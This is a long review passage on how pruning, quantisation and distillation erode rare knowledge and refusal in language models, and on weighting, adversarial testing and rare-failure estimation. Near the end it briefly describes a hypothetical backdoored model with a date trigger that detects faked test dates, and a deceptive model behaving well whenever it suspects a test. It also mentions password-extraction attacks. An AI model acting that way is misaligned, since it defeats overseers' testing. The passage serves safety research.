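Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can sort questions by how well known their subjects are. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 pruning and quantisation methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They divided the PopQA questions into those about common, middling and rare subjects, using each subject's popularity as a proxy for its frequency.

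The original models answered far more questions correctly about common subjects than about rare ones, and this remained true after compression as long as the models still worked. But the models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on rare subjects. When the researchers removed half the weights in a fixed pattern, the share retained on rare subjects was 23 to 40 percentage points above the overall share. When they removed 5% of the layers, the models failed 19% of the questions on rare subjects that they had previously answered correctly, compared with 38% to 40% for middling and common subjects. On a second set of questions, the order of rare, middling and common subjects was less consistent.

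This counts against a simple rule that compression removes rare knowledge first, but some correct answers are guesses. Some PopQA questions, such as which sport a person plays, have a few common answers that a model can guess without having stored the fact. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 40% of questions about common subjects and 5% of those about rare ones, and guesses another 10% of each correctly. If compression destroys half the stored facts in each group and leaves the guesses alone, accuracy falls from 50% to 30% on common subjects and from 15% to 12.5% on rare ones. The model then seems to have kept 60% of its common knowledge and 83% of its rare knowledge, even though it lost half of each. The rare facts that a large model has learned may also be unusually easy to store, since it never learned most of the others.

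*ACE-Compression* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Compressed models kept more of their score on C-Eval, a test of broad academic knowledge, than on RoleEval, which asks about particular people and characters. The gap was modest after quantisation and wider after pruning. But the tests differ in subject and difficulty as well as in the rarity of their facts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency either.

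Both results also depend on how the compression method selects what to remove or alter. Many methods run the model on a small sample of ordinary text, called calibration data, to estimate which weights matter. In *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), calibrating with reasoning problems instead of web text raised a Llama model's accuracy on a maths test from 37% to 55%, with half the weights removed in both cases. A behaviour that never appears in the calibration data could therefore degrade even if the smaller model has enough capacity for it.

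A model that has lost a fact often remains confident. Under mild to moderate compression, Wu and colleagues found that the median confidence in newly wrong answers stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6. Low confidence would therefore be an unreliable sign that a compressed medical assistant had lost a drug warning.

### Refusal after pruning and quantisation

Most studies of safety after compression measure refusal, usually by sending a model openly harmful requests and counting how often it declines. The drop in refusals varies greatly.

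Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in several number formats. The paper measured quality with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and format, quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model stored in GPTQ, a 4-bit format, while its BERTScore rose by 8 points.

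A shortage of bits can't fully explain this. According to an AI judge, GPTQ changed refusal rates by as much as 51 points and AWQ, another 4-bit format, by as much as 57. Q4_K_M, which also uses roughly four bits per weight, never changed them by more than 3 points. Earlier research had linked refusal to a direction in a model's activations. Kadadekar found that direction almost unchanged in every quantised model examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing. This suggests that quantisation can disrupt refusal without removing the feature it depends on.

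Von Rad and colleagues compared pruning, quantisation and distillation on the same tests. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), refusal to help with misuse, and willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's.

| Original model | Compression | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
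|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half the weights pruned, any pattern | 84 | 40 | 101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half the weights pruned, fixed pattern | 61 | 31 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 100 | 81 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled to about half the size | 95 | 61 | 84 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Half the weights pruned, any pattern | 90 | 79 | 77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Half the weights pruned, fixed pattern | 83 | 51 | 89 |
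| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 99 | 99 | 87 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Distilled to 43% fewer parameters | 92 | 57 | 72 |

General performance and safety were almost uncorrelated (−0.04) across all 17 compressed models. Pruning half of Llama's weights removed most of its reasoning ability but left its safety score intact, whereas the same method reduced Qwen's safety more than its reasoning. A model that reasons badly may look safer than it is because it can no longer write a usable answer to a harmful request.

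In the smallest models too, pruning seriously weakened safety but damaged some other abilities more. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Scores for maths and function calling (writing correct commands for other software) fell to at most 7% of their original values. The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

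Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models on answers written by the originals, a form of sequence distillation into a slightly smaller student. The original Qwen model had refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. A student retrained on equal amounts of text for each skill, including safety, largely copied this behaviour. In another run, a planning program divided the text to maximise the predicted total score and assigned none to safety. That student refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. Its overall safety score was still 99% of the original's, because the score averaged the two kinds of request and the improvement on harmless requests offset the decline on unsafe ones. Both students had the same number of parameters, so the difference came from the retraining data.

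### Refusal after distillation

The same explanation probably applies to some widely used distilled models. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 had a training stage with a safety reward model based on 106,000 labelled prompts. Its developers trained smaller Llama and Qwen students on about 800,000 of its answers, but documented no safety training for the students.

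The loss from distillation was small on at least one set of tests. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six of these students with the models their training started from. The starting models identified risky content with 76% accuracy, and the students were about two percentage points less accurate. Additional safety training then raised the students to 83%, so they had enough capacity to outperform the starting models.

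Distillation on harmless text can also remove refusals from a student model that already has them. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They distilled larger models into them using about 15,000 ordinary instructions, with and without the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The percentages in the table are the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test, and the numbers in brackets are scores for following ordinary instructions.

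| Student | Before distillation | After, without chat markers | After, with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% (19.8) | 30% (24.8) | 40% (29.0) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% (22.4) | 14% (23.6) | 20% (30.2) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 18% (22.5) | 18% (24.0) | 31% (29.0) |

On another test, Gemma's figure rose from 16% to 51% after training with the markers, but only to 19% after training without them. Training with the markers probably changed behaviour more because people use the models with the same markers. None of the students changed size, so they must have had enough capacity for the refusals they lost.

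Adding safety examples doesn't always prevent the loss of safe behaviour. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe after distillation meant to make them resist jailbreaks. It also cites concurrent work in which matching the teacher's probabilities damaged safety more than training on its written answers.

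Other students have gained from a safe teacher. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters whose developers had included safety material from the beginning of its training. A student of the same size learned from it by on-policy distillation on prompts from that material, then went through ordinary safety training. When the researchers later trained the student on maths problems, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a model that had received only the ordinary safety training. The student also scored 48% on general tests, compared with its teacher's 27%. Similar transfers worked for larger students. The study shows that distillation can pass on safe behaviour when the prompts elicit it, but none of the students was smaller than the teacher, so it did not test whether that behaviour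 survives when the student has less capacity.

None of these studies comes close to testing whether models lose a rare catastrophic behaviour. Openly harmful requests are easy to recognise, and developers train models on many thousands of them. Refusing them is therefore a common behaviour with a large loss gap in safety training, and the theory gives little reason to expect a small student to drop it first. When models stop refusing, as they often do, the main causes seem to be later training that doesn't call for refusal and compression methods that happen to disturb it.

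### A model of reliability and safety

A falling refusal rate can mean two things. The model may have become worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it may simply have become readier to answer everything. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, propose a model that separates the two. Let $R$ be the probability that a model answers an ordinary request and $S$ the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. Then

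$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} + \ln\frac{S}{1-S} = K$$

where $K$ measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio, to rate tests for a disease. Making a model more cautious raises $S$ and lowers $R$ but leaves $K$ unchanged.

Du and colleagues checked this against earlier measurements of a model with an adjustable refusal threshold. $K$ stayed close to 3.5 as the threshold changed. At that value, a model can answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of hazardous ones. If it has to refuse 99% of hazardous requests, it can answer only about 25% of ordinary ones.

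The formula gives Dhoka and colleagues' original Qwen model a $K$ of about 3.4, and the student retrained without safety text about 2.8. With only 100 requests of each kind, that difference is within sampling error. Most of the fall in refusals, from 97% to 50%, came from a greater readiness to answer rather than from the lower $K$. A developer could perhaps reverse this shift with a little training or a different threshold. If $K$ had collapsed, the student would have to relearn the distinction between the two kinds of request.

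In Du and colleagues' theory of distillation, a student's $K$ rises if its teacher treats the two kinds of request differently. They then consider a chain in which each student becomes the teacher of a smaller one. If the students have no initial preference for answering or refusing, their equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dK}{dl} = -aK + 4\gamma \tanh\frac{K}{4}$$

Here $l$ counts the generations, $a$ is the share of $K$ lost in each generation because the student is smaller, and $\gamma$ is how strongly training ties a student to its teacher. For small $K$, the second term is close to $\gamma K$, so the ability to recognise hazards shrinks to nothing over the generations if $a$ is larger than $\gamma$, and settles at a stable level if $\gamma$ is larger. A third case can arise if untrained students would answer, or refuse, more than about 79% of all requests regardless of content. In part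 of this range, the ability survives only if the first teacher's $K$ is above a threshold.

The researchers derive the link between $a$ and size from a simple example network and say that the theory explains why much smaller students deteriorate. But they tested only the trade-off between $R$ and $S$, and did not compare the predictions about repeated distillation with any real chain of students. The theory also ignores how often hazardous requests occur and treats them all as one class, so it can describe a student that gets worse at recognising danger in general, but not one that recognises every danger except a particular pair of drugs.

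### Reporting what a student loses

Wang argues that developers should measure such losses directly, and describes distillation as a "lossy projection". A teacher model has many observable properties, such as its answers, its confidence, when it refuses and how it handles rare cases, but training and evaluation use only some of them. A student can match the teacher on all of those and still differ on the rest.

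For a capability $c$ outside the main score, Wang defines the loss as

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_c}\big[\, d_c(\phi_c(T,x), \phi_c(S,x)) \,\big]$$

where $\phi_c$ is an observable sign of the capability, $d_c$ measures the difference between teacher and student, and $D_c$ is a set of inputs on which the capability matters. The important change is from the everyday distribution to $D_c$. If the medical assistant loses its warning about a lethal drug combination, its ordinary average loss rises by 0.000005. Measured only on questions about that combination, the loss rises by 5.

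The result still depends on how broadly the developer defines $D_c$. If $D_c$ contains equal numbers of questions about a thousand drug combinations, losing the warning for one of them raises the average by only 0.005, which would be easy to miss. A lethal combination would count no more than a mild one, unless $d_c$ reflected the stakes.

Wang proposes that every distillation paper include a Distillation Loss Statement. It would describe the intended use, the main score, the other capabilities that matter, how much of each the student should preserve, and the difficult inputs used to test them. It would then list the losses found, the losses the developers accept, and what these mean for deployment. Wang doesn't ask for lossless distillation, since some of a teacher's behaviour may not be worth keeping.

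Similar testing has been done on models that analyse computer code. Wang cites MetaCompress, which rewrites programs without changing what they do and checks whether teacher and student still agree. It found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed. Rare dangers are harder to cover, because somebody has to think of a capability before it can appear in the statement. The statement also records a loss without identifying its cause, so a developer would still not know whether to use a bigger student or better data.

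### The missing experiment

An experiment would have to vary frequency, stakes and student size independently to find the cause. Existing work covers parts of this. Gu and colleagues varied the frequency of biographies and the size of the model, but they did not use distillation and their facts had no stakes. Mansurov and colleagues distilled a hidden refusal into students of two sizes, but did not vary how often it applied. Sarkar and Deka varied the student's width, but did not check which individual features the student lost.

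A suitable experiment could use invented drugs, so that no model already knew the answers. Researchers would teach a large model many rules about pairs of these drugs. Half the rules would warn of a fatal reaction, and half would describe something trivial, such as a change in the colour of the tablets. The two kinds would need equally long and equally predictable wording, so that they had the same loss gap and took about the same capacity to store. After checking that the teacher knew every rule, the researchers would distil it into students under these conditions:

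| What varies | Possible settings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a rule | One input in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 | Finds the threshold frequency |
| Stakes | Fatal or trivial reaction | Tests whether danger in the text has any effect |
| Weight in the loss | Equal, or ten times higher for fatal reactions | Tests what happens if the loss records the stakes |
| Student size | The teacher's size, a third, a tenth, a thirtieth | Separates capacity from other causes |

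The experiment would need enough examples of even the rarest rules. Getting a thousand examples of a rule that applies to one input in 100,000 requires 100 million inputs. At 100 tokens each, that is 10 billion tokens, as many as Anshumann and colleagues used. Rules that apply to one input in a million would require ten times as much text. The researchers would also have to run each condition from several random starts and test every rule directly.

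If capacity is divided according to how much each rule contributes to the training loss, the rarest rules should be lost first, and the stakes should make no difference when all inputs have equal weight. Giving the fatal rules ten times the weight should protect them about as well as making them ten times as frequent. If fatal rules survived better than other equally rare rules without extra weight, the students would probably be relying on features for danger learned from other text. If a student as large as the teacher also lacked the rare rules, the cause would be slow learning or forgetting rather than limited capacity.

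A second version could replace the fixed rules with a more general skill, such as recognising from an ambiguous message that someone has taken an overdose. Such a skill would be harder to match with a harmless equivalent, but closer to the behaviours developers most need to preserve. This version would also test whether skills that need more capacity disappear at larger student sizes than equally frequent short rules.

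## Giving rare cases more weight and testing the result

A developer who knows which failures would be dangerous can put the stakes into the loss by multiplying the loss on each dangerous case by a weight. If behaviour $i$ has the weight $w_i$, its loss contribution becomes

$$w_i f_i g_i$$

Suppose a student's threshold frequency is one in 10,000 and a warning matters on one input in a million. With a weight of 100, the warning contributes as much to the loss as a similar behaviour that matters on one input in 10,000, so the student should just begin to learn it. A student with a tenth of the parameters would have a threshold about 14 times as high, if the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured for invented biographies applies here, so it would need a weight of about 1,400.

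These weights are set as high as needed to keep the behaviour. A developer could instead weight each example by the harm a failure would cause, which would make the average loss a rough estimate of expected harm. But if a death counted a billion times as much as a clumsy phrase, a handful of examples could determine nearly everything the student learned.

### Weighting and oversampling

Instead of multiplying the loss on a case by 100, a developer can show the student that case 100 times as often. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods are equivalent if every training step uses all the data. With small batches, the average gradient is still the same, but weighting gives it a higher variance. In batches of 1,000 inputs, a weighted one-in-a-million case appears in about one batch in 1,000, and its contribution to the gradient is 100 times its normal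 size. An oversampled case appears in about one batch in ten, and its contribution is the normal size. The mean square of the contribution is therefore 100 times larger with weighting.

Li and colleagues trained translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. Gradient size varied more from batch to batch with weighting (variance 2.25) than with oversampling (0.62). Oversampling lowered the loss on Romanian faster, although both methods reached the same loss after enough training. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) reports the same advantage for resampling in regression and classification.

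Adam may widen the gap between weighting rare cases and oversampling them. If a rare behaviour has parameters to itself, a weight of 100 multiplies both its gradient and the typical gradient size that Adam divides by, so the update stays about the same size. Oversampling makes the updates more frequent. A weight should still matter for parameters that the rare behaviour shares with common behaviours, which is where they compete for capacity.

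Oversampling can lead a student to memorise the few examples it sees repeatedly. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, heavily oversampled Romanian began to overfit while French was still improving. They therefore tried oversampling heavily at first and then returning to the natural proportions. In a test with eight languages, this raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 3.1 points for the languages with the least data and lowered it by 0.2 points for those with the most. This schedule could fail for a rare warning, because a behaviour below the threshold frequency may fade once the extra examples stop. Removing competing material also raises a behaviour's share of the data, as when Gu and colleagues trained on only half of their biographies.

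### What the extra weight costs

Giving a rare case more weight adds no capacity, so a student that is already full has to lose something else to keep the warning. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, using more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The models had plenty of data and were trained almost to convergence, so the number of parameters was the main limit. When a model translated from English into two languages, a language with a share $p$ of the training examples did about as well as it would have in a separate model with $p$ times as many parameters. This held for models of every size, and German shared capacity no better with French than with Chinese. When models translated from two languages into English, each language did better than its share would suggest, presumably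 because both used the same ability to write English.

The marginal-value rule predicts a similar split. If two languages are equally hard and the loss on each falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ with its number of parameters $N$, the best division is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.3, a language with 10% of the examples would get about 16% of the parameters. The smallest share that Fernandes and colleagues tested was 5%, and a language consists of many skills, each with its own threshold. Capacity could therefore divide smoothly between languages even if there is a sharp cut-off for a single warning.

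Storing one warning in the student may raise its ordinary, unweighted loss very little. Suppose the warning takes 100 bits. In Gu and colleagues' knapsack theory, each bit at the threshold lowers the average loss by the threshold frequency, here one in 10,000. Replacing 100 such bits with the warning would therefore raise the loss by about 0.01 bits per input. Ten thousand warnings of this size would displace a million bits, including some that each lower the loss by more than those at the threshold.

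Weights can also cause false alarms. Suppose the student can't distinguish two kinds of message about tablets, and 1% of them call for a warning. Without weights, the loss is lowest if the student gives the warning a probability of 1%. With a weight of 100 on the dangerous messages, the best probability is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.01}{100 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 0.5$$

About half of the harmless messages would then get a needless warning. A student that could tell the messages apart could avoid these warnings.

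### When weighting changes nothing

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, weighting either animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had vanished for most weights. Two networks trained with different weights gave an image the same label about as often as two that differed only in their random initialisation. Weighting also failed to correct for a shortage of examples of one animal. The results were similar when Byrd and Lipton trained a language model, BERT, to recognise paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the main finding.

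The usual classification loss explains why. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a margin $m$, the loss on it is roughly $e^{-m}$. Multiplying this by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing all the margins, and eventually a shift of 5.5 makes almost no difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that linear models which can separate the training data all approach the same boundary, whatever the weights. The weights change only how fast they get there. If a linear model can't separate some of the data, the weights permanently affect its solution on that part.

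The effect of the weights fades slowly. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the distance from the final boundary shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes before BERT's predictions settled under the more extreme weights, whereas developers usually fine-tune it for three or four. Byrd and Lipton also found that penalizing large parameters, which keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but doesn't limit parameter size, did not. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes changing the loss so that it falls as a power of the margin. A weight then rescales the margin by a constant factor, which still matters when the margins are large.

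Even when a network is large, giving rare cases more weight in the loss can help it learn them sooner. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with ten each. Without the extra weight, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. When the rare digits were given more weight, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, training ends with the same solution with or without the extra weight. If a large student lacks a behaviour because it learns that behaviour slowly, extra weight may therefore help it catch up.

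### Why weights should matter for a small student

In distillation, if a student has the capacity to match its teacher on every input, its loss can reach zero everywhere, and no choice of positive weights changes which student is best. If it lacks that capacity, the weights influence where it makes its errors. In the earlier example of a student that had to give a common and a rare input the same score, a weight of 99 on the rare input would move that score from 1.93 to 0, halfway between the teacher's two scores. The student would then be moderately wrong about both inputs instead of badly wrong about the rare one.

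Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this dependence on size in real networks. They used the photographs of celebrities in which blond men are rare, and weighted the examples so that blond men, other men, blond women and other women contributed equally to the loss. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had error rates above 60% on their worst group, although their average error was lower. Without weights, networks of every size did badly on their worst group.

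The researchers' explanation is that a large network can memorise the few blond men it sees and otherwise rely on a shortcut, such as treating signs that a person is a woman as evidence of blond hair. A small network can't memorise them, so the extra weight on these examples pushes it to use features of the hair itself. In simulated data, large networks no longer did worse than small ones once the researchers removed the misleading shortcut. The result supports giving rare cases more weight when training small students, but it doesn't imply that small students are generally safer.

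A student distilled from a large language model is often trained on each input only once or a few times, and could not memorise them all anyway, so it should be closer to the small networks in this experiment than to the large ones. Some evidence points the other way. *STaR-DRO* (2026) gives extra weight to high-loss groups when fine-tuning language models, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, benefited most. The paper suggests that a model needs enough capacity to use the extra emphasis. Both findings can be right, because a weight can redirect capacity only if the student has enough to represent the behaviour.

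Between these extremes, a weight can work but has to be larger than the frequencies suggest. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed what happens when a developer retrains only the last layer of a network to separate a rare class from a common one. Let $\pi$ be the frequency of the rare class and $\delta$ the number of dimensions of the layer's input divided by the number of training examples. With squared error and normally distributed data, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

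$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

The first term, the ratio of the two frequencies, is the usual choice of weight. If both $\pi$ and $\delta$ are 0.2, that ratio is 4 but the right weight is 7. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight makes the error rates equal, so the developer needs at least half as many rare examples as the layer has dimensions. A layer with 1,000 dimensions needs at least 500.

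### Training on the worst group

Choosing weights by hand requires guessing how much extra emphasis each behaviour needs. Worst-group training adjusts the emphasis automatically. The developer sorts the training data into groups and minimises the highest of their losses:

$$\min_S \; \max_g \; L_g(S)$$

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this fails, as weights do, in networks that fit all their training data, because when the average training loss is close to zero, so is the loss of every group. When they penalised large parameters more strongly or stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in three tasks.

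The method can also work in distillation. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022), a smaller image classifier did better on its worst class after distillation with a worst-class objective than after standard distillation. *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) surveys related methods for teachers that are poor at rare classes. Some reweight the distillation loss, as Kim does, and others combine several teachers, each trained on a less uneven part of the data.

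The groups have to be known in advance, and each group's loss is still an average. If all questions about drug combinations form one group, the student can lose the warning for one lethal pair without much effect on the group's loss. A group with many wrong labels may also always have the highest loss and take capacity from everything else. The method protects whichever group has the highest loss, which need not be the one with the highest stakes.

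### Capping the penalty for catastrophes

Weighting and grouping both require training examples of the rare case. If no training input calls for the warning, even a weight of a million has no effect. Searching for examples at random is slow. A very large penalty makes it slower, because a single catastrophe can dominate the estimate of how good a policy is.

A mathematical result about bandit problems, in which a learner tries out several options and then has to choose one, shows a way round this. The learner has $K$ fixed policies. On each input, a policy earns a reward of at most $b$ and has some probability of causing a catastrophe. The learner subtracts $1/\tau$ times that probability from the reward, where $\tau$ is the risk it tolerates. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, a standard method needs a number of trials proportional to

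$$\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If $b$ is 1 and the tolerated risk is one in a million, the squared term is about a trillion.

The improved method has two parts. The learner measures danger on inputs from a guess about where catastrophes happen, and corrects for having chosen them deliberately. It also caps the penalty at $a(b + \varepsilon)$, where $a$ measures how far off the guess may be. The squared term becomes

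$$\big(b + a(b + \varepsilon)\big)^2$$

which is only 144 for an $a$ of 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. The comparison is somewhat too favourable, because a better analysis of the standard method might need millions of trials rather than trillions.

The cap doesn't change the final choice because at least one policy is perfectly safe and so scores at least zero. A policy dangerous enough to be affected by the cap has an average penalty of at least $b + \varepsilon$, which is more than any reward can offset, so it scores below zero and isn't chosen. Increasing its penalty further would only add noise.

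The assumptions are demanding. The learner must know how often each input occurs in use. For every policy, the learner's guess must give each dangerous input at least $1/a$ of that input's true share of the policy's catastrophes, so overlooking one type of catastrophe breaks the guarantee. Catastrophes during the trials must do no harm, and at least one of the available policies must be safe. A student too small to learn every drug warning might meet this last condition only by declining to discuss drug combinations. The result also concerns a choice between fixed policies, and training by gradient descent may behave differently.

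### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which the model fails, and the developer adds them to the training data. Ziegler and colleagues tried this in 2022 on their classifier for injuries in stories. In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements. The three rounds supplied about 19,000 of the 166,000 passages in the final training set.

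After adversarial training, contractors took 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The failures they found were also somewhat less blatant. On 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 were injurious, the original classifier missed two injuries and the retrained versions missed two or three. This test is too small to tell the classifiers apart, because two misses in 100,000 are compatible with any true rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 14,000.

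Much of the reliability came from a very strict cut-off. The final classifier rejected any passage it scored above 0.18% for injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, since the generator could write another sentence. A medical assistant that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be much less useful.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a later essay from the Alignment Research Center, gives three reasons such a search can miss failures: users may try inputs the testers never considered, attackers may search harder than the testers did, and a deceptive model may behave well whenever it suspects a test. The first problem applies directly to a student that has lost a rare warning. The essay proposes estimating how likely a failure is even when nobody can find an input that causes one.

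### How many tests a low failure rate requires

If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ random tests reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs three million tests without a failure. The total rises to about 4.7 million if one test fails and about 6.3 million if two fail.

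Testing known dangers directly takes far fewer tests than random testing. Suppose a warning matters on one input in a million, and the developer wants missed warnings on fewer than one input in 100 million. Random testing would take 300 million inputs without a failure. But the student meets the goal if it gives the warning at least 99% of the time when it matters, which 300 successful tests on relevant questions can establish. This works only if the developer already knows about the danger and the questions resemble those that people will really ask. Testing a thousand drug combinations separately would take 300,000 tests. A statement of what the student has lost, like the one Wang proposes, could report the result for each combination.

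### Estimating failures without finding them

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether other methods can measure rates too low for random sampling. The tests used small language models with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of artificial text. A model "failed" when its most likely next token was a particular target token, chosen so that this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. To find the true rates, the researchers ran each model on about 4 billion inputs. The estimation methods could use only as much computation as running the model on about 65,000 inputs.

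One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the failure is more common, then reweights the results. If $p(x)$ is the natural probability of an input and $q(x)$ its probability under the altered distribution, each failure counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that made the failure more likely. The other approach, activation extrapolation, needs no failing input. Its best version splits the activations just before the output into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,000 real inputs, this gives about 4 billion combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the failure. It assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

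Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the true rates, which a developer would not have. The adjustment matters because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows, importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

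Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of multilevel splitting, a technique that Ziegler and colleagues had suggested for measuring reliability. It breaks a very rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the failure, then makes slightly changed copies of them. The method relies on a fitted model of which activations are realistic, so an error in that model carries over to the estimate.

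The best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. Wu and Hilton's measure gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Activation extrapolation can do better than splitting under such a measure because it tends to overestimate. When the two errors had about the same penalty, splitting did better in the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods did about equally well in the two-layer model. A developer checking for lethal mistakes would probably prefer the method that overestimates.

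All these tests used tiny models, random text and single-token failures. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032 and notices when testers fake the date. Searching for inputs that trigger the bad behaviour would fail, but looking inside the model might reveal the branch that leads to it. The Alignment Research Center's essay describes how one could estimate the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the features that together cause it. If 20 features must be active at once and each is active on 1% of inputs, the estimate is $10^{-40}$. But the true probability would be much higher if the features tend to occur together. The centre acknowledges that its methods of this kind had not beaten importance sampling, and by 2025 Hilton's team had moved on to theoretical work on simpler networks.

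### Forecasts from the worst test results

In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed using the most worrying results of an ordinary test to forecast failures on a much larger scale. For each test input, the developer measures the probability $p$ that the model gives a certain bad answer and converts it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The developer then takes the highest scores, often the top ten, and plots the logarithm of the share of inputs above each score. If the points form a straight line, extending it gives the highest score to expect from any number of inputs. Suppose one test input in 100 scores above −2, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score, so one input in a million should score above 0. Scores of −2, −1.5 and 0 mean the model gives the bad answer with probability 0.06%, 1.1% and 37%.

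*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the errors of this method. In most practical settings, the method tends to overestimate the risk. But it can dangerously underestimate the risk when a separate type of failure is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. In one illustration, a model had to keep a password secret from about 2,000 prompts, a few of them optimised attacks. The forecast chance that the worst prompt would extract the password was about 35%, but the true figure was about 93%.

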